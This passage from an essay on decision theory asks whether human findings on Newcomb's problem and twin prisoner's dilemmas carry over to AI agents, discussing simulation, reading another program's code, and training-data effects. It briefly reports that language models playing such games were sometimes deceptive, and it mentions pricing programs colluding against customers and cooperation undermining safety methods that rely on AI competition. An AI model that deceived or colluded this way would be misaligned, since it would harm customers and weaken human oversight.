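- an agent that always defects averages (1 − c) × 2s

The difference is 2c − 1, so the cooperator wins if more than half of its games are against copies, however the strangers behave. The designer therefore determines the winner by choosing c, with cooperation winning at 60 percent and defection at 40 percent. Adding more games in the same proportions won't change the winner.

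The reply is stronger if nobody chose the mixture to suit a theory. Suppose someone measured how often deployed AI agents deal with copies of themselves and found that cooperators did better in that mixture. We would then know which disposition does better in the world as it is, which is useful, especially for anyone deciding how to train an agent. But a causalist could accept this result and train her agents to cooperate, just as she would commit herself to one-boxing before the prediction, and still hold that each act of cooperation is a mistake.

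She would find it harder to dismiss agreement among models trained under different reward schemes. An experimenter could train some models on their own points, others on the pair's total, and others by selection among whole policies, then test them all on unfamiliar problems where both sides accept the same measure of success. Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller problem is one candidate, since a buyer who expects to lose money can walk away. If all the models handled these problems the same way, no single reward scheme could explain their agreement.

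## Which human findings carry over to artificial agents

Researchers can test and train artificial agents directly, but they also have decades of results about people, and it is tempting to apply those results to machines. Suppose a careful survey found that 70 percent of people take one box. Someone might draw any of these conclusions from it:

- One-boxing is the rational choice for any agent, including a machine.
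- AI systems will mostly take one box.
- Developers should build AI systems that take one box.

People's choices in Newcomb's problem are evidence that taking one box is rational only if more people take one box than would if it were a mistake. That conclusion extends to a machine only if the machine faces the same problem as the people, with the same beliefs and aims.

The survey can predict AI systems' choices whether or not those choices are rational. If people take one box because they are confused, and models have learned the same confusion from them, the survey will predict the models' choices correctly but provide no evidence for EDT.

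The advice to a developer depends on what she wants the system to achieve and what situations it will face. A one-boxing system may serve her best even if everyone in the survey who took one box was irrational.

How people choose when they think an AI has predicted their choice is no guide to what an AI would choose in their place. In *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, another account of their experiments with a supposed AI predictor, Naito and Shirado (2026) point out that no algorithm predicted anything, so the effects "reflect human psychology alone".

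### Why findings might carry over

The formal theories don't refer to brains. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) describes standard decision theory as applying to any agent with degrees of belief, values and a set of possible acts. Anyone who claimed that one-boxing was rational for a person but irrational for a program with the same beliefs, values and options would have to explain why having neurons matters.

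This is a good reason to think that people and machines share a norm, but the norm may still recommend different acts to them. Naito and Shirado's average participant trusted the AI too little for EDT to recommend taking one box. A program that knows its predictor can run an exact copy of the program should expect near-perfect accuracy, so at the same stakes EDT recommends that the program take one box.

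*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) notes that the theorems of game theory remain true when the players are AI agents. But theorists mostly had human players in mind, and this probably affected which questions they studied.

The prediction that models will choose as people do has a different basis, which is that models learn from human writing. But few people who choose between boxes in an online experiment ever write about it, while philosophers and LessWrong readers do. A model might therefore repeat those writers' opinions without sharing the inattention, or other cause, that led 15 percent of participants to leave a sure dollar behind when a random device had filled the box.

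### Copies, source code and simulations

Neal quotes Ahmed's view that Newcomb's problem "never has faced and never will face any real person", but disagrees, at least about moderately accurate predictors. Still, a person who is told that a machine has made two million correct predictions has good reason to doubt the claim, and her choice may reflect that doubt.

The story is less strange when the agent is a program. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, observe that copying is normal for software, and that different people may use copies of the same agent to act for them. You can predict a deterministic program without understanding it by running it on the same input. Two copies of such a program must make the same choice when their inputs are identical, so in a twin prisoner's dilemma one cannot cooperate while the other defects. A person's closest equivalent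 to such a twin is someone who thinks in much the same way.

Language models are a less perfect example. Kundu and colleagues point out that an exact copy would need the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Models also usually choose with some randomness. But when agents meet, they often already run on models from the same family, which makes them a much closer match than two strangers in a psychology experiment.

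Programs can also read each other's code. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a prisoner's dilemma in which two people each submit a program to play for them. Each person gets 3 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one program defects, the person who submitted it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A program can be written to cooperate if the other program is identical to it and defect otherwise. If both people submit this program, each gets 3, but if one of them submits something else, that person gets at most 1. Even a causalist should therefore submit it if she expects the other person to, because her choice of program affects what the other program does.

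The arrangement is fragile because any difference in the code leads to defection. A more robust program cooperates 1 percent of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. It always ends up cooperating with a copy of itself, after a chain of about 100 runs on average. A program that always defects would average only 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03 against it.

Some artificial agents can read or simulate each other's programs. People have no close equivalent of this, so experiments on human cooperation are a poor guide to how such agents will get on. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarizes research finding that simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also make new threats possible. Language models that played games by reading each other's programs were sometimes cooperative and sometimes deceptive.

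A program that knows others may simulate it also has to consider whether it is the simulation. In one of Conitzer and Oesterheld's examples, a financial regulator places copies of a trading agent in a simulated market to catch a harmful strategy, and imposes real fines if the copies use it. An agent that can't tell the simulated market from the real one has an ordinary causal reason to avoid the strategy in both.

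This is also why, on Neal's argument, CDT recommends one box to a participant who may be a simulation. For a program, we can work out how likely that has to be. Suppose that the predictor runs the program once to see what it will do, and that the program wants its real run to earn as much as possible. Let p be its probability that it is currently the simulation. Taking one box then puts the prize M in the real box with probability p, and gives up the sure sum K with probability 1 − p. CDT recommends one box when

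p × M > (1 − p) × K

With one simulated run and one real run, p is naturally one half, so CDT recommends taking one box whenever the prize is larger than the sure sum. A program that takes one box may therefore be following CDT, and we would need to know what it believes about simulations before counting its choice as evidential.

It isn't always obvious what p should be. Suppose that the predictor runs the simulation only half the time, and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box. Some philosophers would say that a program about to choose should put the chance that there is no simulation at one half, which makes p 1/4, and others would say one third, which makes p 1/3. CDT recommends one box if the prize is more than three times the sure sum in the first case, or more than twice in the second.

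We can check these against the average winnings. A program that always takes one box earns 0.75 × M, and one that always takes both earns 0.25 × M + K, so one-boxing does better when the prize M is more than twice the sure sum K. A causalist therefore gets the best result with the second answer, and an evidentialist with the first. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that this roughly holds for such problems in general. A survey of people who have never wondered whether they were a simulation seems unlikely to help here.

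### When models have learned from people

Models may agree with people only because they learned from them. So if most people and most models take one box, that doesn't show that two independent groups reached the same conclusion.

Here is an invented example. Most of a model's training text favors one box. With probability k, the model simply repeats the majority view. Otherwise it judges for itself, and takes one box 80 percent of the time if one-boxing is rational and 40 percent of the time if it is not. Once we know what the text favors, a one-boxing answer from the model has the likelihood ratio

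(k + (1 − k) × 0.8) ÷ (k + (1 − k) × 0.4)

| Chance that the model repeats the text | Ratio if it takes one box | Ratio if it takes both |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 1/3 |
| 50% | 1.29 | 1/3 |
| 90% | 1.04 | 1/3 |
| 100% | 1 | Cannot happen |

The invented poll of 40 people described earlier gave a ratio of 1.24 in favor of one-boxing. An independent model that agreed would double this to 2.48, but a model that repeats its text 90 percent of the time would raise it only to 1.29. Asking more such models helps little, since seven models that usually repeat the text would give a ratio of about 1.34, compared with 2^7 = 128 for seven independent judges. Even 1.34 is too high, because Kundu and colleagues cite evidence that models from different companies make similar errors.

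The last column, where a model goes against its training text, is more encouraging. In this example such a model must have judged for itself, so its answer counts as much as an independent judge's, however often it usually copies. Real models can also depart from their text for other reasons, such as a reward scheme that favors defection, and those other reasons bring the ratio back toward 1. We would also have to find out which view the text favors.

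People's answers can lack independence in the same way. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* suggests that this happens among readers of one-sided essays. As more people learn about Newcomb's problem from chatbots, human answers may also become less independent of the models' answers.

The more often a model repeats its training text, the better that text predicts the model's answers, and the less the model's agreement adds to the case for one-boxing.

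### The best agent to build and the rational act

A developer who follows CDT can build a one-boxer for the same reason she would commit herself to one box before the prediction. If the predictor will examine the finished program, her design helps cause the prediction. She can work this out without a survey and still think that two-boxing is rational.

James Joyce accepts the main point behind this. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes his dialogue in which a causalist grants that she would have been better off as the one-boxing type, but denies that this gives her a reason to take one box when she faces the choice. If he is right, the best agent to build may be one that chooses irrationally.

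The best disposition and the best act can also seem to differ when nobody is predicting anything. Meacham discusses a case by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (half the apple, then a quarter, and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to Eve, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10 units. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking any given piece. CDT and EDT therefore both recommend taking each piece as it is offered, and if she does, she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. A program with a fixed rule to stop after 100 pieces would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

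Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne do not blame decision theory for this. They think Eve's only problem is that she can't bind herself to a plan. Meacham objects that this amounts to saying she would have been fine in a different situation. His own "cohesive" decision theory, mentioned earlier, evaluates whole strategies instead of single acts. In its evidential form, the value of a complete strategy is

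Σ P₀(w | strategy) × u(w)

Here w is a way the world might be, u(w) is its value to you, and P₀ is your probability before you had any evidence. You find the best strategy and do what it prescribes for your current situation. This requires no willpower or earlier promise, and it removes the conflict between the act and the plan you would have wanted.

However, a causalist developer has no reason to build a one-boxer if the predictor made its prediction before she started work, though an evidentialist developer still does.

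Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the rational act always matches the best disposition in what they call fair problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. They claim that agents who follow FDT "always act as they would have precommitted to act". In one of their examples, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret unless you pay her $1,000. Publication would cost each of you $1,000,000, so she starts the program only if she predicts that you will pay. Once it is running, CDT and EDT both recommend paying, although both would have recommended committing in advance to refuse. FDT still recommends refusing, provided that she has less than a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly targeting someone who would refuse. At that error rate, someone who would refuse loses less than $1,000 on average, while someone who would pay always loses $1,000.

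The philosopher David Gauthier took a similar view before FDT existed. Greene quotes him as saying that a disposition is rational if someone who holds it can expect to do at least as well as with any alternative. The LessWrong post *desirable dispositions and rational actions* quotes a reader who had taken Newcomb's problem as proof that irrationality sometimes pays, but then decided that the proper question was which decision theory, not which decision, leads to the greatest payoff.

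Greene notes that many people in fields related to AI think it rational to leave the $1,000 behind even when both boxes are transparent, and that Arntzenius calls such people "insane". Greene explains the disagreement by saying that they are comparing decision theories while Arntzenius is comparing acts. People who design agents would naturally compare theories.

Schwarz describes a problem for anyone who identifies the rational act with the best disposition. In "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon gives a million to agents disposed to two-box, whereas the original demon gives it to agents disposed to one-box. The best disposition therefore depends on which demon you are likely to meet. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best everywhere, but they would call it unfair to reward agents for what those agents would do in some other problem, though they admit that they have no formal definition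 of fairness. A developer also has to worry about unfair problems if her system is likely to face them.

Conitzer and Oesterheld distinguish the designer's perspective from the agent's own. People who submit programs can use ordinary game theory to choose them, but it doesn't settle how a program should itself reason. Conitzer and Oesterheld want a theory of that too, partly because a learning system would ideally find cooperative strategies on its own. They also complain that the philosophical literature gives little guidance on how to build an agent that follows EDT.

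Developers also should not always want their agents to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld mention pricing programs that could collude against customers, and safety methods that rely on AI systems competing with each other. Even if everyone agreed that cooperating with a twin is rational, a developer might have good reason to build agents that don't cooperate with their twins.

### Four findings compared

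People and models can make the same choice for different reasons, so a human finding carries over to models more reliably when the same mechanism produces the choice in both. Models are easier to test in one respect, because an experimenter can give a model one wording of a problem, restart it with no memory of the first attempt, and then give it another wording. With people, she has to compare different groups or accept that they will remember their first answer.

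| Finding in people | Mechanism in people | Could models share it? | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording affects their choices | Some details draw attention to one side's argument | Yes, and a familiar wording may also prompt a remembered answer | People: two similar experiments in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* had opposite majorities. Models: Kundu and colleagues found that some cooperated less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities |
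| Some may suspect backward causation | They doubt the story, or treat a strong correlation as a cause | They could learn the habit from text, and a model that may be a simulation has a sound causal reason to one-box | People: the second of those experiments explained how the machine predicts, but changed other details too. A sharper test for people or models would vary the prize and ask how likely they think it is that their choice has an influence |
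| They expect others to choose alike | They treat their own inclination as a sign of what others will do | Yes, and with better reason if the other player is a copy or learned from the same text | People: Krueger and Acevedo compared projection with cooperation. Models: Kundu and colleagues varied the stated similarity of the opponent |
| Some switch after reading arguments | They understand the problem better, defer to the experimenter or want to be consistent | Yes, but a model may already know the arguments, or may simply follow the prompt | People: Slovic and Tversky, and later Humphrey and Kruse, used lotteries. Models: Anthropic compared answers after more and less reasoning, which is a related test |
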